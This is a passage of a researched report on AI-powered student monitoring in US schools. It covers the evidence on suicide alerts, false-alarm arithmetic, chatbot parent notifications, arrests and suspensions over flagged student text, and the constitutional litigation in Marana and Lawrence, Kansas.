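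The evidence for some other approaches is stronger. *The effects of interventions preventing self-harm and suicide in children and adolescents* (Morken, Dahlgren and colleagues, 2020), an overview of systematic reviews, found moderately certain evidence that school programs that teach students and staff about suicide reduce suicidal thoughts and attempts in the short term. It found that the benefits and harms of screening young people for suicide risk were unknown. That screening involved asking teenagers a set of questions, so the finding applies only loosely to software that reads their email, but monitoring is a kind of screening and nobody has yet produced stronger evidence for it.

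Anyone can also call or text 988, the national crisis line, without a school recording it. In the line's first two and a half years, nearly 4,400 fewer teenagers and young adults died by suicide than projected, according to Shastri (2026), in *988 hotline linked to thousands fewer youth suicide deaths since launch*. That figure depends on a projection of what would have happened without the line, so it deserves some of the same suspicion as the Beacon result. The line's obvious weakness is that the student has to make contact.

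### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a good detector will produce mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, 100 are in crisis. The software flags 80% of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,900. That gives 80 true alerts and 198 false ones, so only 29% of the alerts are right, and the software misses 20 students in crisis.

These results depend heavily on the assumptions, as a few variations on the same invented district show.

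| Invented district of 10,000 students | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in crisis, 2% of the rest wrongly flagged | 80 | 198 | 29% |
| Only 20 in crisis | 16 | 200 | 7% |
| 100 in crisis, 0.5% of the rest wrongly flagged | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| As in the top row, but human reviewers discard three-quarters of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones | 72 | 50 | 59% |

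The software in the top row sorts 9,782 of the 10,000 students correctly, so it is 97.8% accurate, but software that never flagged anyone would be 99% accurate. Bark's figure of more than 95% accuracy for its severe alerts, which Sumner and colleagues report, therefore doesn't tell a school how many of its alerts will be real. In the top row, 29% of alerts are real. That is not far from the result in Lawrence, Kansas, where school officials judged almost two-thirds of their Gaggle alerts to be nonissues.

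The example also leaves out time. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of students every month, a ten-month school year would bring 1,980 false alerts. Some districts get far more alerts than that. New Franklin, Missouri, which uses a free version of Bark, has about 400 students and has had hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. Even 200,000 would be 500 per student. Bark also flags things like profanity, so most of these alerts were presumably not about suicide. A staff member said the software had helped the district identify some students who may have considered self-harm. But nobody can read 500 alerts per student, and an important one could easily go unread.

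Whether 198 false alarms are too many depends on what happens to those students. Many people would accept that number to find 80 students in crisis if each false alarm led to a short, friendly talk with a counselor, but few would if each one brought a police officer to the door. A counselor at a Vancouver high school said that an alert gives her school's staff a chance to meet a student they might not have met before. Schools choose the software and the response separately, and the response probably matters more to whether the alerts are worth having.

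Chatbots can reduce false alarms in a way email could not, because the software can ask the student about a possible risk. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes a school wellness chatbot that does this. When its safety system detects possible risk, the chatbot says it is concerned and asks whether it understood correctly. If the student says yes, it asks what is happening. In a severe case, it also points the student to a crisis line, helps with a safety plan and alerts school staff. If the student says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours. Some students in danger will say no, and a day may be too long for them. Still, a student who confirms the risk has a part in the decision to alert an adult.

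### What a live alert needs and what a kept record adds

All the evidence so far, from the Polk examinations, the Vancouver counselor's cases and the Beacon counties, concerns live alerts rather than logs of ordinary prompts. These alerts require only the flagged text, a little surrounding text and the student's name.

People who want schools to keep more than this can make four arguments, and they are not equally good.

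The best argument for connecting a student's entries over time is that danger shows up as a pattern. Sumner and colleagues found that the variety of earlier alerts predicted a severe one far better than any single kind did, and nobody can see that variety in isolated entries. *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk* describes a similar dashboard, which uses social media posts to show school staff each student's estimated suicide risk over time. But the Bark researchers counted flagged items and total activity, and didn't need the text of unflagged items. A school could delete unflagged entries and keep only these counts for each student, under a code instead of a name if it liked. Even Lightspeed, which scores every student, looks back only 30 days.

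Patterns of earlier alerts also predict severe alerts less well than they appear to. Suppose one in 20,000 students with no earlier alerts later has a severe one. A student with 79 times that risk would still have only about a one in 250 chance, so nearly all students with the worst histories would never have a severe alert.

A second argument concerns threat assessment, in which a small team of administrators, counselors and often police judges whether a student who has made a threat intends to carry it out. The context of a threat can clear a student as well as incriminate one. Police arrested a Tennessee girl over a chat message, and her mother says the context showed it was a joke. This is a good reason to keep the whole conversation around a threat, but a weaker reason to keep six months of everything else. Over half a year, most people would ask a few questions that look sinister next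 to a threat, so a longer record could make the team's judgment worse.

Third, a school that deletes everything can't check its software. A school can count false alarms by keeping the alerts and noting what staff found, but counting the students the software missed is much harder. In the invented district, 20 of the 9,722 students without an alert are in crisis, so a random sample of 500 would include only about one of them on average. It would be more efficient to start with students known to have been in crisis, such as those a friend brought to the counselor, and check whether the software flagged their prompts. That requires a record of unflagged text. The school could keep the record for a short time and use codes instead of names, with one person holding the key, because the researcher needs to match a student to an outcome but doesn't need to know who the student is.

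The last argument is that a record can be evidence after a death. Parents may want to know what their child asked a chatbot and what it answered, and a court may want to know whether the chatbot made things worse. Only a full log is sure to hold that conversation. It would matter to a grieving family, and it might help protect other children if it exposed a fault in the chatbot. But it comes too late to help the student, and the chatbot company may well have its own copy. The log could also be evidence about the school. If Dana, the tenth-grader in the earlier example, came to harm, her school would have a dated record that it had held her words all along under a label for cheating.

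### When the chatbot company raises the alarm

Chatbot companies also see what students type. They see it before schools do, on every device, and can warn someone without the school keeping a record.

The school attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 raised the question of when AI companies should alert the police. News organizations reported afterwards that OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without alerting them. If so, better detection would not have helped, because the company had already found the account but had not reported it to anyone outside. But students who will attack a school are far rarer than students at risk of suicide, so a much larger share of alerts about attacks would be false. Almost everyone who types something violent enough to lose an account will never attack anybody, and reporting them all would send police to a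 great many homes.

In July 2026, OpenAI began telling parents when it deactivates their teenager's ChatGPT account over violent threats, provided the parent's account is linked to the teenager's. It already notified linked parents of some dangerous conversations. A parent can ask questions that a police officer can't, without creating a police record. The change doesn't cover adults' accounts or teenagers whose parents never linked theirs.

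The notices themselves may not be reliable. In October 2026 Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, published its tests of ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI had launched on August 18. Testers used more than a dozen new teen accounts, each linked to a parent account. Posing as teenagers in crisis, they talked explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between a few minutes and an hour. OpenAI aims to notify parents within an hour, but none of the accounts triggered a notice (Common Sense Media, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026).

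Parents' accounts did receive notices about two other teen accounts, which testers had used for weeks. Before the teen version launched in August, testers sent 990 prompts from one account, and psychiatrists had judged 541 of them serious enough to call for crisis resources. Two notices arrived, three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from the other account, of which 251 called for crisis resources. Two notices arrived, both within an hour of the testing on those topics, though neither gave the time of the conversation. The late notices came before the launch, and since then Common Sense Media has found that notices often don't come at all.

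OpenAI disputes the tests. It told Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, that much of the testing took place before the parent and teen accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Common Sense Media then checked and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its conclusion that notices depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is, though only two accounts produced notices. Slow linking could explain some of the missing notices, but not those from accounts linked for longer than OpenAI says is necessary.

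The notices seem to have become faster. When Common Sense Media tested them in November 2025, they took between 24 and more than 48 hours, and some never came, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. Mental health apps made for teenagers were faster still in Common Sense Media's tests, where the same kind of disclosure led to a phone call to a parent or guardian within 15 minutes.

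Districts can't yet count on OpenAI to warn a parent in time, which strengthens the case for schools to run their own live alerts. A school alert can also go to a counselor when the student is afraid of the parent. But if Dana had typed her sentence into ChatGPT's phone app, her school wouldn't have seen it, and OpenAI could have notified a parent only if one had linked an account to hers.

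## Arrests and school discipline in Tennessee, Florida and Arizona

An alert identifies a student to an adult, who may offer help, call a parent or make an arrest, depending on the people involved and local rules. In three cases from Tennessee, Florida and Arizona, Gaggle flagged something a teenager had typed on a school account or laptop. Two of the students went to jail, and the third missed 11 days of school. Only the Florida student was using a chatbot. The other two cases began with a joke among friends and a sentence the student deleted, and students often type both kinds of text into chatbots.

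### A school chat in Fairview

In August 2023, a 13-year-old girl at Fairview Middle School in Tennessee was messaging classmates on a chat tool tied to her school email. They had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican", which she isn't. One friend wanted to know her plans for later that week, and she replied, "on Thursday we kill all the Mexico's." Gaggle flagged the message, and police arrested her the same morning.

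Officers interrogated and strip-searched her, and she spent the night in a cell, her mother told Lurye. Her parents say in their lawsuit against the school system that they couldn't talk to her until the next day. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required a psychological evaluation. The district didn't respond to the AP's request for comment, so the public account comes mostly from her family.

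Her mother calls the message wrong and stupid but says the context showed it wasn't a threat, and she blames software that picks up words without their context. The software is only partly to blame, because the message on its own names a day and a group of people to kill, and any system built to catch threats should flag it. The adults could have read the rest of the chat in a few minutes, and they were able to ask the girl what she meant, but she still spent the night in jail.

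State law may have left the school little choice. In 2023 Tennessee passed a zero-tolerance law that requires schools to report any threat of mass violence against a school to the police immediately. The law probably didn't cover the girl's message, which didn't mention a school. But administrators have reason to report even a likely joke, because failing to report a real threat breaks the law. Monitoring also increases the number of messages that schools may have to report. Without Gaggle, the school would have learned of the joke only if one of the girl's friends had repeated it.

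Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, told Lurye that the school system hadn't used the product as Gaggle intends. He said its purpose is to find early warning signs and step in before a problem reaches the police, and that this should have been "a teachable moment". That is a reasonable description of what should have happened, but a weaker defense of the product. A district that must report threats immediately can't always treat them as teachable moments, and in Florida Gaggle's alerts go directly to police officers.

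### A question to ChatGPT in DeLand

In September 2025, a 13-year-old at Southwestern Middle School in DeLand, Florida, typed "How to kill my friend in the middle of class" into ChatGPT on a school laptop. Euronews' *Florida teenager arrested after asking ChatGPT how to kill his friend* reports that Gaggle immediately alerted the campus police officer, who found the student. He said he was just joking with his friend, but officers arrested him and took him to jail. Footage of him getting out of a police car in handcuffs spread on social media.

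The alert had served its safety purpose once the officer found the student. Someone had to reach him quickly, check for a weapon and make sure the friend was all right, which required knowing his name. The arrest came afterwards and served other purposes. None of this required a record of his earlier prompts.

Police and schools have a serious argument for acting on every threat. A few words on a screen don't reveal whether a student has a gun, and an officer who wrongly dismisses a real threat can't undo the mistake. People in Florida also remember the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, where a gunman killed 17 people. Even hoaxes take up police time. FOX 35's *2 Florida students accused of school threats blamed them on bullying* (2025) traces the arrest videos that the Volusia County sheriff's office posts on Facebook to a vow the sheriff made a year earlier,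 after officers spent hours on hoax threats at several schools. If fear of arrest stops students from joking, the remaining alerts are more likely to be real, which would help with the many false alarms that any detector of rare events produces.

Deputies in the county also arrested a 15-year-old at Deltona High School that month after he typed on his school laptop that he would bring a gun to school and shoot another student. Gaggle alerted the deputy stationed at the school, and deputies detained the boy before he boarded the bus home. He admitted writing the threat and said other students had been picking on him. Critics of monitoring would find it hard to argue that the deputy should have received this alert a day later or without the student's name.

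The same day, deputies arrested a 13-year-old at another school who had drawn a rifle with a date, a time and a phrase cursing his school. He told investigators he had been trying to deal with bullying by himself and had not reported it. The sheriff's office said both boys would face second-degree felony charges.

Authorities can act on every threat without arresting every student who makes one. Both investigations uncovered a student who said others were bullying him, the kind of early warning that vendors say their software is meant to find. The videos could make such warnings rarer, because a bullied student who has seen a classmate in handcuffs may well stop typing where the school can see. Deputies would then miss sincere threats as well as jokes.

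Who receives the county's alerts first also matters. A counselor or principal who gets an alert first can read the conversation and decide whether to involve the police, but school staff don't get to make that decision first when the alert goes directly to an officer. FERPA, the federal student privacy law, separately sets conditions for disclosing student records to police.

Arrests can also happen without any school software. Shahar Pasch, an education lawyer in Florida, told Lurye about a teenage client who joked about school shootings on a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and officers arrested the girl at school within hours.

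### An unsent email in Marana

Before school on October 9, 2024, a sophomore at Marana High School, near Tucson, was at home on his school Chromebook, trying to write to his English teacher about a bad grade, as his mother had suggested. Unsure how to begin, he typed a joke about wanting to date the teacher's sister and deleted it, then typed another about his grade being in the toilet. The third read, "GANG GANG GIMME A BETTER GRADE OR I SHOOT UP DA SKOOL HOMIE." When he read it aloud, his mother told him to delete it in case he sent it by accident. He did, and closed the laptop.

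Within an hour, the principal and the school's police officer phoned his mother. Gaggle had sent the principal a screenshot of the draft. His mother said she had been in the room, the draft was a joke and he had never meant to send it. The principal suspended him that day for 10 days and pushed for a longer suspension.

According to the family's complaint, as reported in Arizona Agenda's *Keyboard crime and punishment*, a hearing officer questioned the student for less than a minute, and the district approved a 45-day suspension. KGUN 9's *Marana High School parents sue MUSD after student is suspended* adds that he could reduce it to 11 days by completing three counseling sessions. After appeals, the district cut the suspension to nine days, but he had already served 11 and attended two of the sessions. Star-Telegram's *Student types, deletes shooting ‘joke’ in email in AZ, suit says* instead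 describes the final decision as nine more days of suspension. The family's lawyer, Aaron Baumann of Arizona State University's First Amendment Clinic, considers the nine-day length significant because a student can't appeal a suspension of less than 10 days to the school board.

The family sued in federal court in 2025, in *Merrill v. Marana Unified School District*. They claim that the district violated the student's rights to free speech and due process, meaning fair procedures before a punishment. The district asked the judge to dismiss the suit. The case was still before the trial court in September 2026, according to Dunn (2026), in *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron*, a column in Education Next. The central question, whether a school can punish a student for words he typed at home and deleted, remained open.

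Some facts in the complaint suggest the school never believed it faced an attack. It didn't lock down or evacuate. It let the student onto campus to take the PSAT, a practice college entrance exam, and he sat by himself while he waited for his mother to pick him up. When he returned from his suspension, nobody asked him about his mental health or his access to guns.

The district can cite the timing in its defense. A month earlier, a 14-year-old had killed two teachers and two students at Apalachee High School in Georgia, and a wave of hoax threats followed. Tucson police arrested an 11-year-old over one of them. The next day the Marana principal asked parents to talk to their children about such jokes and warned that they could lead to expulsion or a long suspension. "Students feeling comfortable making statements about hurting others will not be tolerated," she wrote. Parents and students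 had fair warning about jokes, but few would have thought it covered one that a boy told only his mother.

They had less warning about deleted text. The district's website says that it scans all student email and may forward objectionable messages for discipline, which a reader could easily take to mean only sent messages. But Gaggle's own description, quoted in EFF's *Amicus Curiae Brief of Electronic Frontier Foundation in Support of Plaintiffs’ Opposition* (2025), says its web monitoring captures concerning content that students type into forms, chats and emails, including drafts and unsent text. EFF, a digital civil liberties group, filed the brief to support the student. By Gaggle's description, a student could type a question into a chatbot, delete it without pressing Enter and still set off an alert.

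Other monitoring software can do this too. A student journalist in West Palm Beach told Lurye that two students at her school had typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert picked it up, and staff or police took the students away about five minutes later. She pointed out that an adult could delete a joke like that without being arrested.

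### What the First Amendment lets a school punish

Public schools are part of the government, so the First Amendment limits how they can punish speech. The main test for speech at school comes from *Tinker v. Des Moines Independent Community School District* (1969), in which students wore black armbands to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that a school can punish speech that materially and substantially disrupts school or invades the rights of others. A school doesn't have to wait for the disruption if the facts give it good reason to expect one. Education Week reported that in March 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Arizona, held that *Tinker* also protects elementary students, though their age is a factor.

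Schools have less power over what students say off campus. In *Mahanoy Area School District v. B.L.* (2021), a Pennsylvania school had removed a girl from its cheerleading squad for a year over a vulgar Snapchat post she made at a convenience store on a Saturday. The Court sided with her, 8 to 1. It reasoned that parents, not schools, are normally responsible for children off campus, and that a school able to police speech both on and off campus would control everything a student says. It added that schools have an interest in teaching students to tolerate and practice free expression. But the Court did not draw a firm line, and it said schools could still act against some off-campus speech, including threats aimed at teachers or students and breaches of rules about using computers.

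A separate standard covers true threats, which are serious expressions of an intent to commit violence. The First Amendment doesn't protect them anywhere. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that the speaker at least consciously ignored a substantial risk that others would take the words as a threat of violence. A 13-year-old joking with friends who know she is joking is unlikely to meet that standard.

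A school can often suspend a student without proving a true threat, because disruption may be enough, so words that justify a suspension may not support a criminal conviction. In Missouri, a student sued the Jackson R-II district, which had punished her over a message that, by the district's account, led it to cancel school and activities. The district argued that criminal rules about threats don't govern school discipline. In its *Opinion, Memorandum, and Order* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri ruled partly for the district and returned the case to a state court.

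Courts have reached different results on writing that stays private. *Student's Facebook Rant Ruled Free Speech* (Walsh, 2015) describes an Oregon eighth-grader who wrote to friends from home that a teacher "needs to be shot". A federal judge found that the student hadn't intended to threaten the teacher or communicate with her, and ruled the post protected speech. The case that Baumann considers closest to Marana's involved a Louisiana teenager who drew his school under attack. The drawing stayed in a closet for two years until his younger brother took the sketchbook to school. A federal appeals court held that the drawing was protected.

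By contrast, in *McNeil v. Sherwood School District* (2019), which EFF's brief also cites, the Ninth Circuit upheld an Oregon student's expulsion over a hit list he kept in a private journal at home. He hadn't shown it to anyone at school, but it named classmates, and police found guns in the home.

The Ninth Circuit's approach matters most for the Marana student because its decisions bind the Arizona court. EFF summarizes the rule as requiring both a sufficient connection to the school and a credible threat of violence, which probably overstates students' protection. In a later case, according to Daily Journal's *Chen v. Albany School District*, the Ninth Circuit upheld an expulsion over off-campus social media posts because they had a sufficient connection to the school, although they were racist posts about classmates and not threats of an attack. A credible threat seems to be one way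 to establish the connection, and harassment of particular students another.

The student's draft names no target, and according to the complaint, there was no sign that he could or would act on it. If the judge treats the draft as off-campus speech, he has a strong case, a view Dunn shares. The school could have strengthened its position by asking about guns and his state of mind, questions worth asking after any threat for safety alone.

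The district's better argument is that anything a student writes on a school Chromebook or in a school Google account is on-campus speech, wherever the student is. A school has a legitimate interest in how students use its equipment, and few people would object if it punished a student for emailing a threat to a teacher from a school account at midnight. But Marana students must have a school Google account, and the district monitors those accounts day and night. EFF argues that under the district's rule students would never be off campus in practice, and that the rule would burden families who can't afford a second laptop the most. A judge could reject the district's blanket rule and still count the use of a school account as one factor.

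A ruling against the district wouldn't necessarily stop it from capturing drafts, because this case is about punishment. The Lawrence, Kansas lawsuit challenges monitoring itself as an unlawful search under the Fourth Amendment.

### Applying the tests to prompts

A chatbot prompt is more like the Marana draft than a Facebook post. No other person receives it, so it can't frighten a classmate or disrupt a lesson unless it is passed on, often by the monitoring software. As Baumann told a radio station, the school knew about the draft only because of its surveillance. A district could reply that students know it reads what they type, so they should expect their words to reach the school. If courts accept that reply, a school can gain more power to punish private writing by monitoring more of it and announcing that it does.

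The DeLand prompt is harder to defend against school discipline, because the student typed it on a school laptop and mentioned a friend and a class. *Mahanoy* would help him little if he was at school. A prosecutor might still struggle to show that he had threatened his friend, because he put a question to a chatbot.

A school that wants to avoid punishing protected speech can't rely on courts to catch its mistakes in time to help the student, even when the student has a good claim. The Marana student had served his whole suspension long before his case reached a judge. In Illinois, a student sued after being disciplined for a private Snapchat message telling one fellow student that another should "go back to wherever u came from". The judge first dismissed the speech claim, then let it proceed in March 2026 (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Claim of Unconstitutional School Discipline for Snapchat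 Among Friends Can Go Forward*, 2026).

### How often monitoring leads to discipline

Surveys suggest that discipline is a routine use of monitoring. In 2022 CDT found that 78% of teachers whose schools used monitoring software said it had flagged students for disciplinary action. Only 54% said their schools had used it to refer students to a counselor or another qualified adult, and 44% said it had led to police contacting students.

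These percentages are of teachers who knew of such cases, so they don't show that schools discipline more students than they help. Teachers probably hear about a suspension more often than a visit to a counselor, which staff try to keep private. CDT also counts screen-viewing software as monitoring, so some of the discipline may have been for something as minor as playing a game in class.

The teachers' answers about purpose are stronger evidence because they don't depend on hearing about individual cases. Seventy percent said their school used monitoring to determine whether a student had broken disciplinary policy, while 47% said it was used to find students in a mental health crisis and 45% to find students who needed urgent intervention to keep others safe. Parents and students support monitoring most strongly when it protects students from harm, but schools seem to rely heavily on it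 for discipline.

There is no sign in the later figures that police involvement is growing. In 2022, 37% of teachers at schools with after-hours monitoring said police received after-hours alerts directly. CDT's later *Out of Step* survey put the figure at 23%, though differences in the questions or in who answered them may explain part of the drop. Laird and colleagues surveyed schools again in 2025 and found that the harms to students persisted.

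Schools can also use prompt logs to discipline students without a safety alert. Laird and colleagues found that 71% of teachers felt an added burden in working out whether students' work was their own. More than a third said a student at their school had lost credit for an assignment after the school proved the student had used AI to cheat. Between 12% and 17% reported each of three other outcomes: a detention or suspension, a failed class, and an accusation that the school couldn't prove or later found to be wrong. Teachers reported no significant increase in these consequences, but the survey took place in the summer of 2025, a year before GoGuardian released a log that labels conversations for academic dishonesty.

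A log could make some school discipline fairer. A student whose teacher wrongly suspects her of having ChatGPT write an essay could point to a transcript in which she only asked it to explain a metaphor. But a log works much better as evidence against a student than for one. A transcript of a finished essay is close to proof of cheating, but a student whose transcript contains no essay could still have used a phone, which the school's log doesn't cover. Students who rely on a school laptop are also easier to catch than those with their own computer.

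Old records can also make a new remark look worse. In late 2024 a technical college in South Carolina suspended a student for a calendar year after she said that another person should be "blasted". The college argued that she had made others feel unsafe, citing both the remark and an unrelated, year-old video of her firing a gun off campus. *Student punished for 'blasted' comment wins court battle* (Piro, 2026), published by FIRE, a free speech group that had found her a lawyer, reports that a federal court sided with her in August 2026. A school with a searchable log of every student's prompts would already have months of old records to look through, sorted by name.

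## The Lawrence, Kansas lawsuit and the evidence on self-censorship

Unlike the Marana student, who sued over a punishment, nine current and former students in Lawrence, Kansas, sued over the monitoring itself. They argue that scanning everything every student writes is an unlawful search and interferes with free speech. The court has set a trial for January 2027. A claim behind the lawsuit is that students hold back when they expect the school to read what they write. Most researchers who have tested this claim have done so only by asking students.

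### Gaggle and the student newspapers

Lawrence's school district began scanning students' Google accounts with Gaggle in November 2023 to catch signs of self-harm, bullying and violence. Lurye reported that Gaggle wrongly detected nudity in photos from one photography class and deleted them from the students' Google Drives, and that the principal's office called the students in. Some students had backups that showed the alert was false. District officials later adjusted the settings. Natasha Torkzaban, who graduated in 2024, said Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay because it contained the words "mental health".

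Reporters at The Budget, Lawrence High School's student newspaper, kept drafts and confidential material from sources in their Google Drives, so a flag could show administrators a story before the paper published it. With help from lawyers at the Student Press Law Center (*Lawrence HS censors student journalists after they sue district*, 2025), they argued that the monitoring violated the First Amendment and two Kansas laws, one protecting reporters' sources and the other protecting student publications from censorship. They also pointed out that Gaggle blocked flagged emails, which could delay a message from a student asking for help.

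Hundreds of students and staff supported the student journalists, and in April 2024 the district agreed to exempt their files from monitoring. The exemption may not have worked, because the district went on monitoring the journalists, according to Smith's Kansas Reflector story, *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. Gaggle had also failed to detect messages about self-harm that the students sent to test it.

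### What 1,200 alerts contained

The Associated Press obtained Lawrence's alert data through a public records request. Over ten months, Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including more than 200 false alarms from homework, and considered roughly 400 worth their attention.

Most alerts in the hypothetical district of 10,000 students were also false, so a high share of false alerts doesn't make Gaggle unusually bad. But if Gaggle's staff reviewed these alerts first, as the company advertises, two-thirds of those they passed on were still false. Officials may also have wrongly dismissed some alerts, and the count doesn't include anything Gaggle missed.

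The district's best argument concerns the other third of the alerts. School officials say the software has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. If there were 60 in those ten months, one alert in 20 would have been an emergency. Gaggle cost the district $53,000 for the 2024–25 school year, so each emergency would have cost less than $900 to find, which few people would consider too much. "Sometimes you have to look at the trade for the greater good," Anne Costello, a school board member, said at a meeting in July 2024. But outsiders can't easily check the officials' claim without knowing how they define "imminent", what period the claim covers, and how many of these students an adult already knew about.

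The homework figure is the more worrying one for chatbots, because most of what students type into them at school is schoolwork, and a lot of schoolwork is about death, war and despair. Dana's class is reading *Hamlet*. If she pastes Hamlet's speech about whether to go on living into ChatGPT and asks what it means, a classifier has to tell that the speech doesn't express her own feelings.

### The suit and a quiet change of software

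The students sued on August 1, 2025, naming the district, the school board and an assistant principal. They asked for damages and a permanent injunction against the monitoring. The Lawrence Journal-World article *Lawrence school district sued in federal court for use of AI-powered surveillance* quotes their complaint about "drag-net searches and seizures" carried out without suspicion of anyone. The students said administrators had made one student describe every image in her art portfolio, and that students got their work back only after months of asking.

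Lawrence High's principal then told The Budget not to report on the lawsuit. The district soon withdrew the order, but the editor said a teacher had warned that the paper's adviser could suffer if the story ran. The students asked for an emergency order protecting the paper. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Memorandum and Order* (2025), Judge Kathryn Vratil denied the request because the district had already lifted the ban and she saw no evidence that it meant to reinstate it. She also noted that Kansas law protects advisers who refuse to censor students. In The Budget's *Victory court notes journalism advisers legal protections* (2025), the editors say they held the story until they were sure their adviser was safe. This is a documented case of students delaying lawful speech because they feared an administrator's reaction, not the software.

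In late October the district asked Vratil to dismiss much of the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. The superintendent, Jeanice Swift, truthfully swore to this, but the district's court papers didn't mention that it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product. Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025) reported that the new software scanned students' Gmail, Docs and Drive for signs of self-harm, threats and indecent images. It cost $14,700 for the year, and the school board votes only on purchases above $20,000.

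The students amended their complaint in November to cover the new software and added that families couldn't opt out. The Lawrence Times' *Students allege open records violations in amended lawsuit* describes a father who asked Free State High School, the city's other high school, to exempt his son. The principal said she had no power to do it. He then wrote to several district administrators and board members, and learned more than two weeks later that it wasn't possible.

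### What the judge has decided

In her first major ruling, on April 8, 2026, Vratil rejected the argument that the change of vendor had ended the dispute. Apart from the switch, she wrote, the defendants "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior", as quoted in The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. A district therefore can't escape a lawsuit like this one by buying the same service from another company. She also narrowed the case, as detailed in Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*.

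| Question | Where it stood at the end of September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did scanning students' accounts violate the Fourth Amendment? | Undecided; the claim continues against the district |
| Did flagging and removing students' work violate the First Amendment? | Undecided; the claim continues against the district |
| Can the students sue the school board, the principal or the assistant principal? | No; Vratil removed all three from the case |
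| Can students who have graduated ask the court to stop the monitoring? | No, because it no longer affects them |
| Does the court still need to act on the ban on covering the lawsuit? | No; the principal has said in writing that the journalists are free to report |
| Did the district break the Kansas Open Records Act? | Yes |

No court has yet ruled on whether the monitoring is constitutional. The graduates lost only their requests for an injunction and for a declaration that the monitoring is unlawful, because people who have left school face no future harm from it. Since students often graduate before a lawsuit ends, a challenge to school monitoring can easily run out of plaintiffs who can ask a court to end it. Two of the nine plaintiffs were minors when the suit began.

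### The fight over records

The students have won outright only on public records. In October 2025 student journalists asked for contracts, messages and other documents about the switch to ManagedMethods. Kansas gives public agencies three business days to hand over records, explain a delay or refuse in writing. The Budget (2026) reports that the district acknowledged the requests, sent nothing more for three months, and then quoted a fee of $12,815, including lawyers' time at $200 an hour. A former adviser to the paper could not recall such a charge in 15 years of helping students file requests.

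Vratil ordered a proper response by April 13. The district sent its first documents a day late, about 1,800 of nearly 27,000 potentially relevant items. Swift testified that the delay was partly due to concerns about student privacy, but the documents still included student email addresses that the district should have removed. In June, Vratil ruled that the district hadn't acted in good faith and called its response "drawn out, hollow and perplexing", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*. In July she set the district's payment at $112,425 in attorney fees and $1,055 in costs. Schneider (2026), in *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, puts the trial in January 2027.

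The fee award bears on the safety argument because the only measured false alarm rate for Lawrence came from a records request. It does not show whether monitoring is lawful or useful. Without records from the new system, nobody outside the district can tell whether ManagedMethods does better or worse than Gaggle did. Courts elsewhere may be less helpful to people seeking such records. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, sued the Grapevine-Colleyville district in Texas for records about its monitoring of students, and in March 2026 a state court ruled for the district.

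### Whether a school can search everyone

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the leading case on schools is *New Jersey v. T.L.O.* (1985). After a teacher caught a 14-year-old smoking in a school bathroom, an assistant vice principal searched her purse for cigarettes. He found them, noticed rolling papers, searched further and found evidence that she had been selling marijuana. The Supreme Court upheld the search. It held that the Fourth Amendment applies to school staff, but that they can search students without a warrant or probable cause, which police usually need.

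A school search must be justified at the start and reasonable in scope. To be justified, the school ordinarily needs reasonable grounds to suspect that searching this student will turn up evidence of a broken law or school rule. To be reasonable in scope, the search must fit its purpose and not be too intrusive for the student's age and sex and the seriousness of the suspected offense.

If Dana's teacher finds a sentence in her Hamlet essay that begins "As an AI language model", the teacher has grounds to suspect cheating, and looking at Dana's chatbot conversations about that essay would probably pass both tests. Reading six months of her other conversations might fail the second.

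Software that scans everyone's files has trouble with the first test because it starts before the school suspects anybody. A flag can't justify the scan, since the school gets the flag by scanning. It can, however, give a person a reason to open a particular file. In Lawrence about a third of alerts turned out to matter, which may well be enough, since the Supreme Court has described the school standard as a "moderate chance" of finding wrongdoing.

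One of the district's answers is that there was no search, because students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on platforms the school owns. *T.L.O.* doesn't settle this. The purse in that case belonged to the student, and the Court expressly left open what privacy students have in lockers, desks and other school property. A school Google account is more like a locker than a purse, although students keep far more private things in it. *Beyond the Classroom* (Cai, 2026), a post on a Northwestern University law journal's blog, describes lower-court rulings that support each side. One upheld the scanning of emails on a school's servers because the school had notified students. Another recognized a student's privacy in personal social media messages.

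Another answer is that some searches don't need individual suspicion. In *T.L.O.* the Court declined to say that suspicion is always essential, and it later allowed random drug tests of school athletes in 1995 and of students in other extracurricular activities in 2002. Lower courts have generally allowed metal detectors at school doors. Preventing a suicide or a shooting is at least as good a reason for a search as keeping student athletes off drugs, and a program that discards everything it doesn't flag is arguably less intrusive than a urine test.

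Those searches had limits that the scanning in Lawrence lacks. Students could avoid a drug test by not joining a team, but Lawrence families couldn't opt out. The Court stressed that schools tested for particular drugs and didn't pass the results to the police. A metal detector finds metal but doesn't reveal what else students are carrying. Gaggle scanned essays, emails and pictures, and schools elsewhere have passed its alerts to police.

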